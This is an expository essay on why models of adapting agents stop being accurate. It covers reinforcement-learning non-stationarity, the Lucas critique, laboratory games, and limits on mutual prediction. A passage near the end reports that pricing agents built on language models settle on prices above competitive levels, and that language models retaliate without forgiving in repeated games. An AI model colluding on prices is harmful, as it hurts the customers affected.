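# Non-stationary environments and why accurate models of agents stop being accurate

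## Stationary environments and models of agents

A model of an agent is anything used to predict what the agent will do. It can be as simple as a tally of how often a driver lets others in, or as complex as a neural network. An agent here means anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes: a person, a firm, a program or a trained AI model. People build these models from records of past behaviour and expect that behaviour to continue, which it often does. But agents learn, their owners retrain them, and they respond to what others do, including what others do because of a model. A model that was accurate when it was built can therefore become inaccurate, even though its maker made no mistake.

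Several fields have studied this problem, mostly under the name of non-stationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) reviews work on it in game theory, machine learning and the mathematics of repeated gambles, and finds that each field makes its own assumptions, often unstated, about how other agents change. The problem is hard to avoid for trained AI systems because developers rely on models to predict which outputs people will approve of, tests to forecast how a system will act after release, and monitors to flag harmful activity. Each of these is based on data from a particular moment, and further training changes the system, sometimes in direct response to the model's scores, the tests or the monitors.

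### States, rewards and stationarity

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe the process as a loop. The agent observes the state, the situation it faces, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was for the task. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action or into probabilities of actions. Its learning rule determines how it changes that policy after experience.

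The standard mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that once the current state is known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

An environment is stationary if the probabilities of next states and rewards, given the current state and action, do not change over time. A stationary environment can still be unpredictable, like a roulette wheel that nobody tampers with. Learners need stationarity because it makes the results of past trials evidence about current choices. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that in a completely chaotic environment, past experience becomes irrelevant and learning impossible. Most real environments are between stationary and completely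 chaotic.

### The environment as one agent sees it

The natural model for several agents is a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a transition function, and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. The next state depends on the actions of all the agents together (the joint action), rather than on a single agent's action.

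Take two agents, A and B. Write P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that state s′ follows state s when A does a and B does b. Write π(b | s) for the probability that B's policy gives to action b in state s. A chooses a without knowing b, so the transition probabilities that A actually faces are an average over the things B might do:

Q(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) × π(b | s)

The probability of reaching s′ is the sum, over B's possible actions, of the probability that B chooses the action times the probability that s′ then follows. A's expected rewards are averaged in the same way. If A faces several agents that choose independently, the product of their policies replaces π.

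Q depends on B's policy, π. If B changes π, Q changes too, even though P, which describes the physics and the rules of the game, stays the same.

Malenfant (2026) proves in *Reinforcing the World's Edge* that, while B's policy stays fixed, A's sequences of states and actions have the same probabilities in the averaged environment as in the full game, and the same expected reward, whatever policy A follows. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), fixing the policies of only some agents leaves a smaller game for the rest. Treating other agents as part of the environment is therefore sound in principle, and problems begin when those agents learn. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues conclude that ordinary single-agent methods suffice if the other agents are not learning.

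### A merging example

Driver A may merge in front of driver B. If B yields, A gains 1. If B does not yield, A has to brake and swerve back, and loses 2. Waiting is worth 0. Each pair of actions leads to its outcome with certainty, so all the chance that A faces comes from B. If B yields with probability p, merging is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

which is positive whenever p is above two thirds.

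Suppose A has watched B meet 100 other drivers and yield to 90 of them. A correctly models B as yielding with probability p = 0.9. Merging is worth 0.7, so A merges. But B remembers A, and B's probability of yielding to A drops by 0.1 after each merge. The table shows six merges, with A keeping its original estimate throughout.

| Merge | B's actual p | Actual worth | A's estimate | Actual total so far | Total A expects |
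|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 4.2 |

A's estimate was right when A made it, but acting on it made it wrong. At the second and third merges, A overrates the manoeuvre by 0.3 and then 0.6, but merging is still A's best response, the policy that earns the most reward given what B is doing. The error first reduces A's reward at the fourth merge. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the moving-target problem, in which the best policy changes as the other agents' policies change.

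Adding the new observations to the old tally hardly helps, because the hundred earlier records, though accurate, far outnumber the three that matter. After three merges A would have, on average, 92.4 yields in 103 encounters, which gives an estimate of 0.897, and A would still value the fourth merge at 0.69.

Throughout the table, A's policy is to merge every time and the road stays the same, but A's expected reward falls from 0.7 to −0.8. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call what A faces here the "perspective environment", as opposed to the objective game, which stays fixed.

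Malenfant gives a formula for the maximum speed of this decay. It measures B's change by the largest shift in the probability of any set of B's actions, which here is 0.1 per merge. The expected reward of any action can then change by at most twice that shift times the largest possible gain or loss, or 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 per merge. The actual fall is 0.3. Knowing how fast an agent can change therefore helps estimate how long a model of it will stay accurate.

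### Why a prediction misses

Suppose A merges and B does not yield. At least four different things could lie behind this, and they call for different repairs.

A failure to yield may be noise in a fixed policy. If B yields nine times in ten, A's model already allows for an occasional failure and doesn't need to change. But noise is hard to tell from change with only a few observations. If p, B's probability of yielding, stays at 0.9, B yields three times in a row with probability 0.73. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.7 over the three merges, that probability is still 0.50. Three yields in a row is the most likely result in both cases, and in the second it would reassure A just before merging stopped being worthwhile.

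The change may be drift from outside causes. For example, B's employer might tighten the delivery schedule, so that p falls by 0.1 a week whatever A does. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review by Khetarpal and colleagues, calls this passive non-stationarity because the change doesn't depend on the agent's actions. If the drift is slow, A can keep the model close to accurate by refitting it from time to time.

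The change may also be reactive, as in the table, where p falls because A merges. The review calls this "active" and uses "hybrid" for mixtures of drift and reactive change. When using a prediction changes the outcome, the term is performative prediction. To tell drift from reactive change, A can stop merging. p will keep falling under drift but stay where it is if the change is reactive. If A merges exactly once a week, though, both produce identical records, and further observation won't distinguish them unless A varies its own behaviour.

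The last possibility is an ordinary change of inputs under a fixed policy. Suppose B always yields in light traffic and yields half the time in heavy traffic, and four fifths of A's observations came from light traffic. The overall rate is again 0.9. When A starts commuting at rush hour, p falls to 0.5 and merging is worth −0.5, even though B's policy has not changed. A's model left out traffic as a variable, and A can repair it by sorting the old records by traffic. This repair does not work for reactive change, because the old records describe a policy that B no longer follows towards A.

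Even these distinctions are fairly coarse. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) argues that "non-stationarity" is too broad a label to support useful comparisons, and describes each case by what changes, how the change unfolds over time, and what evidence of it the agent can see. In the merging example, B's policy changes in steps of 0.1, and A sees only whether B yields. If B honked each time its patience dropped, A's problem would be far easier, even though B's policy would change in the same way.

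### Stationarity depends on the description

Tit-for-tat is a well-known strategy for repeated games: cooperate first, then copy whatever the other player did last. The resulting behaviour can switch every round. Yet Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as a stationary strategy, because the rule refers to past actions and never to the date. The same move works on driver B. Put p into the state, alongside the positions of the cars, and write down how it evolves:

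- If A merges, B yields with probability p, and p then drops by 0.1, stopping at zero.
- If A waits, p stays as it is.
- Merging is worth 3p − 2.

None of these lines depends on which encounter it is. If p is 0.7 and A merges, the odds are the same today as they will be next year. So the larger system is stationary, even though both drivers behave exactly as before.

*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) does this in general form. Its "active Markov game" tracks the state of the world and the parameters of every agent's policy. Each agent has an update function that turns its current parameters and latest experience into its next parameters. Since A's action is part of B's latest experience, A can influence B's future policy without direct access to it.

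More generally, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* shows that any Markov decision process whose transitions and rewards vary over time becomes stationary once the hidden time-dependent variable is added to the state. This result is nearly useless on its own. If the variable is just the time, nobody can ever observe the same state twice, and the review describes the fully general case as still unwieldy to solve. Adding p works much better because that one number summarises everything about past merges that matters.

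A second problem is that A cannot see p. Malenfant notes that adding another agent's hidden memory to the state gives a model with a hidden part, which the first agent may be unable to observe. A must then infer p from history, and whether it can do so depends on what it can remember. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) tested agents trained alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, each starting an episode at a random point in its cycle. Agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, worked out the cycle and predicted the partners' next actions. Agents without memory did worse, and agents that received no observations failed to model the partners.

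The information missing from the description can even be the agent's own past actions. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers agents whose actions take effect only after a lag. If the state omits actions that have not yet taken effect, the environment appears to shift for no reason, even though the agent's earlier actions caused the shift.

### Modelling a policy and modelling a learning rule

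"B yields with probability 0.9" is a model of B's current policy, while "B's probability of yielding falls by 0.1 each time A merges" is a model of B's learning rule. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues formalise the learning rule as a policy generating function, which takes a history of observations and returns a policy. They admit that one function could map histories straight to actions, so the division is partly a convention. It is still useful, because a model of the current policy predicts B's behaviour in the next encounter, and a model of the learning rule also predicts it after three more merges, or after none.

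A small change to the example shows how much this can matter. Suppose p also rises by 0.1 each time A waits, up to a ceiling of 0.9, and A knows p exactly at every encounter but doesn't know how it changes. A merges whenever 3p − 2 is positive, so A merges at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, waits at 0.6, and then alternates indefinitely between merging at 0.7, for a gain of 0.1, and waiting at 0.6. A's long-run average is 0.05 per encounter. A driver who knows the learning rule would alternate between merging at 0.9 and waiting at 0.8, for an average of 0.35. A's average is a seventh of that, even though A's model of B's policy is never wrong.

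Learning rules are harder to infer. A's hundred observations of B with other drivers contain no information about how B reacts to A, because those encounters did not change p. To learn the rule, A needs records of B changing, preferably under varied treatment. Lin and colleagues explain that it is difficult to infer policies from such records because all the agents keep updating, so the data never come from one stable set of policies. Researchers have still built methods that estimate learning rules, with some success. But a learning rule can change too. After one frightening near miss, B's p might drop to 0.2 at once and stay there, and A's rule, correct for every merge up to then, would fail just as the original 0.9 did.

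## Why a regularity in behaviour can break when conditions change

Driver A's estimate that driver B yields nine times in ten went wrong because B's yielding depended on how A drove. The general argument has four premises:

1. Someone fits a model to an agent's behaviour under certain conditions.
2. The agent's behaviour depends on those conditions.
3. The conditions change, often because someone acts on the model.
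4. The model does not represent the dependence.

The model's past accuracy therefore does not guarantee its future accuracy, but a change in conditions does not always make it fail. The behaviour may depend only weakly on the conditions that changed, the change may be small, or two changes may cancel out. For example, if B's employer tightened the delivery schedule in the same month that the police began fining drivers who fail to yield, B might still yield nine times in ten, and A would notice no difference.

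The second premise is easy to overlook because records from a single set of conditions don't show the dependence. For example, nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, where the US government stores gold. A statistician who had only Fort Knox's records would find no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies, and might recommend removing the guards.

### Inflation and unemployment

The best-known version of the argument is the Lucas critique of 1976, named after the American economist Robert Lucas. Economists at the time advised on policy using large statistical models, sets of equations fitted to past records of spending, investment, wages and prices. One regularity in these models was the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In simulations, a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.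 Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such simulations provide no information about what the policy would do, even if the equations describe the past perfectly.

The argument starts from an explanation of the curve. Suppose the price of bread rises by 5%. If people want more bread, a baker gains by baking more. If all prices have risen by 5%, the extra money buys nothing extra and the baker has no reason to change anything. The baker sees only the price of bread, so treats the rise as a bit of both and bakes somewhat more. Across the whole economy, output therefore rises above its normal level when prices rise faster than sellers expected. (Lucas works with output instead of unemployment; when output is high, unemployment is usually low.) In simplified form:

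output gap = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, and k measures how strongly sellers respond to a surprise.

Say k is 0.5, and inflation has fluctuated around 2% for so long that sellers expect 2%. Output is then 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below normal in a year with none. An economist who plots the records finds a straight line:

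output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

The −1 at the end of the line's equation is minus half the 2% inflation that sellers expected. If that term stayed fixed, steady inflation of 6% would go with output 2% above normal forever. Once sellers expect 6%, the term becomes −3 and output returns to normal.

People know the new policy in Lucas's calculations, but in the table they learn it gradually, with expected inflation moving half of the remaining distance to 6% each year.

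| Year of 6% inflation | Expected inflation | Output gap on the fitted line | Actual output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 2% | 0.25% |

The forecast for the first year is exactly right, which would unfortunately encourage the government to continue. Lucas saw this pattern in the inflation of the early 1970s, when the fitted curves roughly forecast the first phase but missed the unfavourable shift that followed.

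The slope of the line can change as well. In Lucas's model,

k = β × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where β is how readily sellers move production from one period to another, τ² is the variance of prices between markets, and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. With β = 1 and equal variances, k is 0.5. If erratic policy triples σ², k drops to 0.25, because a higher price for bread is now more likely to be ordinary inflation. A government that relies on surprising people thus weakens their response to surprises.

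Adaptation can also work in the policymaker's favour. Lucas also examined estimates by the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson of how US firms respond to tax changes. Their method treated every change as permanent. But a government that offers a tax credit for investment in a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy machines now instead of later. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. With a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, introducing it increases the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit of the same size would. More realistic delays in investment would probably lower that figure, but the standard method could still understate the effect several times over.

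### Forecasts and the effects of policies

Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept them good by adjusting the equations. When an equation's predictions had been too high for several periods, they lowered its constant by the average error. They also refitted the equations often and rarely used data from before 1947, though it was available. Leaving out old data would have been wasteful if the equations were fixed laws, but it makes sense if their parameters drift.

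Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott developed a formal method in which every parameter takes a small random step each period, so recent observations count for more. The method forecasts well over short horizons, but over long ones the random steps add up and the uncertainty grows without limit. Robert Lucas concluded that a model's success at forecasting the next few quarters is no evidence that it can predict the effects of an untried policy.

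Refitting also comes too late for some changes. If a government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, people who plan ahead will pay part of it out of savings. The share of after-tax income they spend jumps at once, so even a forecast for the next quarter is wrong.

### Modelling tastes and constraints

Lucas's remedy was to estimate how behaviour depends on the policy rule, instead of treating estimated behaviour as fixed. In the inflation example, k and expected inflation are habits that suit a particular policy. The more basic quantities are β and τ². β reflects tastes and technology, such as how willing people are to work more now and less later, and Lucas saw no reason to expect τ² to vary with policy on overall demand. An economist who knows both can work out the line that would hold under steady 6% inflation without having observed it. This is similar to modelling driver B's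 learning rule instead of B's current policy, except that here people respond by reasoning about what benefits them as well as by learning from experience.

The remedy works only if people and forecasters understand the new policy in the same way. If a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people find out gradually, and Lucas saw little hope of predicting what they would do in the meantime. A government that wants to forecast how citizens will respond would therefore have to tell them the new rules.

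Treating a policy change as a single switch from one rule to another is also a problem, because a government that has changed its rule once can do so again, and people who realise this will not treat the new rule as permanent. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon had shown this approach to be open to the same critique that motivated it. Grossman proposes modelling policy as the result of choices too, which in effect makes the government another agent to predict.

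Economists have put the remedy into practice to different degrees. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a simpler version that keeps an existing model's equations and lets only people's expectations respond to the policy. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) applies a more thorough version to agent-based models, which simulate many individual households or firms. The simulated agents usually follow fixed rules, which exposes the models to the Lucas critique. In *ADAGE*'s tax simulation, households use reinforcement learning to learn how much to work and save. They observe the current tax rates, so their behaviour can change with the taxes without retraining. At the same time, a simulated government learns which taxes make households best off. Compared with no tax, the taxes it learned left households better off, and they worked less, saved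 less and consumed more. The households' tastes come from a formula that rewards consumption and penalises working hours, so how well the results carry over to real households depends on whether that formula describes them.

### Whether the economic relations did shift

The natural test is to check whether the coefficients of the fitted equations moved when policy changed. Lucas could point to the constant refitting of the equations and to shifting trade-offs between inflation and unemployment. This evidence is suggestive, but causes other than policy would produce much the same drift, and Lucas accepted that some of it came from sources such as technological change.

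Keynesian economists, whose school had built most of the models, tested for effects of changes in policy regime and for shifts in people's behaviour. They generally concluded that inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s for other reasons, usually citing the jump in oil prices. On this view, the critique is logically correct but explains rather little of the episode that made it famous.

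Both sides could be right. People may not notice a change of policy, or it may be too small to be worth responding to. A real shift can also be hard to detect. In the inflation example, if a new policy raises expected inflation from 2% to 3%, the constant in the fitted line moves from −1 to −1.5. Output also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the economist has ten years of data from before the change and ten from after. Even if the slope is known exactly, the estimated shift has a standard error of about 0.9, and a test at the usual 5% level would detect the shift less than one time in ten. Finding no shift is therefore weak evidence that there was none. An error of 0.5 hardly matters for forecasting next year's output, given the ordinary variation of 2, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to run high inflation for twenty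 years.

### An experiment in which only the rules change

Laboratory games test the second premise more cleanly because the experimenter can change only one condition. In 2012 Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. In a "cycle" version, a player also gets the bonus for requesting 20 when the other requests 11. In a "costless" version, every request below 20 pays 17, so requesting less than 19 costs nothing extra. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) reprints the results.

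| Request | Basic (108 students) | Cycle (72 students) | Costless (53 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 16 or less | 20% | 7% | 16% |

The cycle version differs from the basic game only when one player picks 20 and the other picks 11, which almost never happens. Both games have the same Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theoretic solution. Yet the share of students who asked for 19 rose from 12% in the basic game to 47% in the cycle version. Arad and Rubinstein attribute this to the high numbers being more noticeable and more rewarding in the cycle version.

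Against the students in the basic game, the best request is 17, which earns a guaranteed 17 plus a 30% chance of 20 more, or 23 on average. A player who relied on the old model in the cycle version would ask for 17 again and earn 21.4 on average, 6 less than the 27.4 from asking for 18.

Different students played each version, so these numbers measure how behaviour depends on the rules, not how a single group's behaviour changes over time. The percentages are rough because each version had only 53 to 108 students.

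### Simulated people

A fitted equation cannot incorporate a rule that was absent from its data. Manning and Horton suggest in a footnote that people simulated with language models are less exposed to the Lucas critique, "if at all", because the model can interpret a new policy and reason about its implications.

Manning and Horton tested part of this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With no special instructions, it asked for 19 in 87% of its plays of the basic game, a poor match to the students' choices. They then wrote ten prompts, most of them describing how many steps ahead a player thinks. In the basic game, a player who thinks one step ahead assumes that others will request 20 and asks for 19, a player who thinks two steps ahead asks for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton chose the mixture of prompts that best reproduced the students' choices in the basic game. For comparison,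 they built another mixture from prompts of the form "You always pick 17".

The second mixture matched the basic game perfectly, since enough players who each always pick one number can reproduce any set of percentages. In the cycle and costless versions it repeated the old percentages and did worse than GPT-4o with no instructions. The mixture of reasoners adjusted to the new rules. Manning and Horton measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution matches the real one. The reasoners scored 0.28 in the cycle version and 0.15 in the costless one, against 0.95 and 0.93 for GPT-4o with no instructions. This illustrates Lucas's point well, because the prompts that describe habits fitted the old data better than those that describe reasoning, but failed when the rules changed.

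Manning and Horton then defined 883,320 variants of the game, drew 1,500 at random, and collected choices from 4,249 people, each of whom played a single game. On average, the reasoners assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the model without instructions did, 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model, a well-established theory of how deeply people reason. But they assigned only 1.22 times as much as a forecast in which every option is equally likely, so the other three methods all did worse than that forecast.

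The main limitation for the Lucas critique is that every prediction is about a person's first play of a one-shot game. The players had not learned from earlier rounds or adjusted to each other, but real policies last long enough for people to do both.

The mixture is also fitted, and its share of players who think two steps ahead may depend on conditions, just as k did. There is some evidence that it does. When Manning and Horton ran the basic game online with the numbers 1 to 10, the most common choice was 8, whereas the students' most common choice, 17, corresponds to 7. The two games have the same strategic structure, so a fixed mix of reasoners should have played them alike. Something about the people or the setting had changed how deeply players reasoned, or how deeply they thought others would.

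The claim has decent support for changes that can be described in a prompt, such as a new payoff, but none yet for changes that people learn about by living through them, as most people did with inflation in the 1970s.

### AI systems that change their own surroundings

An AI system that many people use can alter the conditions that produced its training data. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that this is a central problem for AI and that the field treats it as a side issue. They call the usual approach solipsistic because developers train a system on fixed data, score it with fixed measures, and treat other agents as part of the environment. Akbir made a similar criticism in an earlier essay, using the example of a child who gets wet in a playground. The cause might be rain or another child with a water gun, and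 the difference matters because only the other child can be persuaded to stop.

Trivedi and colleagues define a "train-test-deploy gap" as a system's expected reward on historical data minus its expected reward once others have responded to it. They identify three channels for these responses: people change their habits and skills, institutions rewrite their rules, and other algorithms retrain.

They also define a "self-undermining" system as one for which a change that improves its results on historical data makes its results in use worse. Driver A can illustrate this. Suppose that A merges in a fraction x of encounters, and that B's probability of yielding settles at 0.9 − 0.5x. Merging is worth 3p − 2, as before, so A earns on average

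x × (3 × (0.9 − 0.5x) − 2) = 0.7x − 1.5x²

The old records reflect only the first term, because p is always 0.9 in them. Based on those records, A should merge every time and earn 0.7 per encounter. That policy actually loses 0.8 per encounter, a gap of 1.5. A does best by merging in about 23% of encounters, which earns an average of 0.08 per encounter. If A merges more often than that, the results predicted from the old records keep improving while the real results get worse.

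Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens whenever other agents' responses are large enough and harm the system that provokes them. The proof is sound, but the result depends mainly on those two conditions, and how often they hold is an empirical question.

There is good evidence that people change in response to systems that guide or assess them. Among the studies that Trivedi and colleagues cite, one found that habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and another found that predictive text makes writers more likely to use the phrases it offers. Insurers set premiums by monitoring how people drive, and drivers can adjust their driving in response. Search engines have changed their ranking methods for two decades because website owners try to manipulate their rankings.

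Very little of this evidence measures the gap, which would require comparing one system's expected results with its actual results after others had responded. The loss of skill is real, but satellite navigation works just as well for a driver who has forgotten how to read a map. The studies of pricing algorithms fit even less well. Algorithms that learn against each other can settle on prices above the competitive level, and Trivedi and colleagues report that agents built on language models do so too. These prices are bad for customers but profitable for the firms that use the algorithms, so the responses help the systems that provoke them, as with the tax credit. Such cases support the paper's broader concern that interacting systems can harm third parties, but they aren't examples of self-undermining.

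Trivedi and colleagues make a stronger claim in their title. They argue that more capable systems exploit patterns harder and so provoke sharper responses, which means greater capability won't produce cooperation by itself. They cite language models that retaliate without forgiving in repeated games, and learning agents that keep finding unexpected exploits. These results are consistent with the argument, but they don't show that the problem gets worse as systems improve. Showing that would require measuring systems of increasing ability in the same setting.

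Trivedi and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves: if other agents adapt, a capable enough system could model the adaptation and stay accurate. Lucas's remedy is a version of this idea, and driver A's problem goes away once A knows that B's patience runs out. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a large deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data, that people respond to predictions about themselves, and that behaviour can combine in too many ways to model. They add that open societies would not accept being steered by even a perfect predictor, because people are entitled to contest decisions that affect them. That may well be right, but it is a reason not to use such predictions and doesn't affect their accuracy.

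Trivedi and colleagues' main evidence that prediction has limits comes from financial markets. If a study shows that a certain kind of share tends to be underpriced, its readers can largely remove the pattern by buying those shares and bidding up the price. For example, a share that costs 100 and will be worth 110 in a year returns 10%, but the return falls to 4.8% if they bid the price up to 105. Markets are an extreme case, because traders profit by removing the pattern, while few people stand to gain from making a navigation app's predictions wrong. Even in markets, a pattern can take time to disappear. One study that Trivedi and colleagues cite found that price differences between cryptocurrency exchanges often lasted for days.

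The lack of precedent is harder to overcome. A developer can collect some data on how people respond by releasing a system to a small group first, but people may respond differently to a large release. For example, if one restaurant in a city uses an algorithm to set its prices, its competitors may not notice. If every restaurant uses one, each algorithm learns from prices that the others set, and a trial with a single restaurant would not show what happens then.

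## Limits on predicting an agent that is also predicting you

Driver A could avoid errors by modelling how driver B adapts. But if B is also modelling A, A's forecast of B has to allow for B's forecast of A, which allows for A's forecast of B, and so on. Game theorists have studied for decades whether two such agents can learn to predict each other. They can if each agent's beliefs don't rule out what the other is actually doing, but this condition is hard to meet.

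### When mutual prediction works

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the main positive result. In its model, players repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees everything the others do, and starts with beliefs that assign a probability to each policy the others might be following. After every round, the player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favours the policies that best predicted the latest actions. The player always chooses a best response to their current beliefs, and values later rewards less than earlier ones.

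Kalai and Lehrer proved that these players eventually predict the course of the game accurately if each gives some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual policy. This condition is known as a grain of truth. When it holds, their play also comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's policy is a best response to the others'.

A small grain is enough because of how Bayesian forecasts work. The forecast is a weighted average of what all the candidate policies predict. If the true policy starts with weight w, then for any sequence of actions

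forecast probability ≥ w × true probability

Suppose the opponent always plays heads and w is one in a thousand. Each time the player gives heads a probability of only 90%, the forecast probability of the whole sequence shrinks by a tenth. That probability can never fall below one in a thousand, so the player can make forecasts this poor in at most 65 rounds, however long the game lasts. If w is one in a million, the limit is 131 rounds.

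*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where the condition holds. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is always a policy of the same kind, with a particular round for switching to defection. Each player's real policy is therefore one that the other considers possible, and the two end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

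The example fails if the players add tit-for-tat to the list, because the best response is then no longer on it. After a round of mutual defection, for instance, a player may do better by cooperating once to find out whether the other player copies the move, and no policy on the list does that.

### Best responses that fall outside the beliefs

The economist John Nachbar argued that beliefs tend to produce best responses that the same beliefs rule out. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. A wins a prize if the sides match, and B wins one if they differ. Suppose the prizes make A prefer heads whenever B's chance of heads is above 45%, and make B prefer tails whenever A's chance of heads is above 55%. Each player looks only one round ahead.

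Each player also believes the other is flipping a biased coin and starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After seeing h heads in n rounds, the player estimates the chance of heads as (h + 1) / (n + 2). The table shows the first ten rounds.

| Round | A's estimate that B plays heads | B's estimate that A plays heads | A plays | B plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | heads | heads |
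| 2 | 67% | 67% | heads | tails |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | heads | tails |
| 4 | 40% | 80% | tails | tails |
| 5 | 33% | 67% | tails | tails |
| 6 | 29% | 57% | tails | tails |
| 7 | 25% | 50% | tails | heads |
| 8 | 33% | 44% | tails | heads |
| 9 | 40% | 40% | tails | heads |
| 10 | 45.5% | 36% | heads | heads |

In every round in the table, each player has a definite preference and acts on it with certainty, which produces long runs of the same side. In round 7, A gives heads a probability of 25% when B is certain to play heads. A's beliefs cover every bias a coin could have, but B's real policy isn't equivalent to flipping a coin of any bias, so A's beliefs contain no grain of truth.

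A could add B's actual rule to the list of possibilities. But that would change A's best responses, and B would then need a longer list as well. Nachbar proved that this process has no satisfactory end in a broad class of repeated games that includes matching pennies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out the result as four conditions that no class of policies can meet together:

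- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a policy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another policy in the class.
- **Purity:** for every policy that randomises, the class has a deterministic one that only ever picks actions to which the randomising policy gives more than some minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a policy in the class that is close to a best response.

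The four conditions conflict in matching pennies. Suppose a class meets all of them. It contains A's near-best response, and therefore also a deterministic policy that always picks a side A is fairly likely to pick. If B plays that policy with heads and tails swapped, B shows the opposite side from A in a fair share of rounds, for as long as they play. But B's policy is deterministic and in the class, so A learns to predict it and should win almost every round.

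### Matching pennies with unknown prizes

Nachbar's result leaves open whether other beliefs, or a non-Bayesian learning method, would do better. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that for some simple games no beliefs or learning method would do better.

Foster and Young start with a game of matching pennies played for a dollar. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Each player can then correctly predict the probability of the other's next move, though not the move itself, and Foster and Young require only the probability.

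The prizes then change. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes these things or minds paying for them.

Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, ending on heads. A expects tails next and plays tails to match. But if B predicts A well, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction fails. The same problem arises for any pair of definite choices, because one player would always want to switch. For both to predict well, at least one must choose at random, and the other must know the probabilities.

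A perfectly rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same. Say that B values buying the cone at −3, eating the chips at 2, buying the milkshake at −4, and drinking the coke at c. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.5, then for B

heads is worth 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 2 = −0.5

tails is worth 0.5 × c + 0.5 × (−4)

The two are equal only if c is exactly 3. If c is 3.01, B plays tails for certain. The next day B might put A's probability of heads at 0.52, and the two would then be equal only if c were about 2.54.

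Foster and Young assume that each player's tastes are numbers drawn at random from a continuous range, once, before the game begins. B's predictions depend only on B's initial beliefs and on the moves that both players have seen. On any given day, only finitely many histories are possible, so there are only finitely many predictions B could be making. One could in principle list every value of c that would ever make B indifferent, and the probability that a number drawn from a continuous range is on that list is zero. So neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them is predicting badly.

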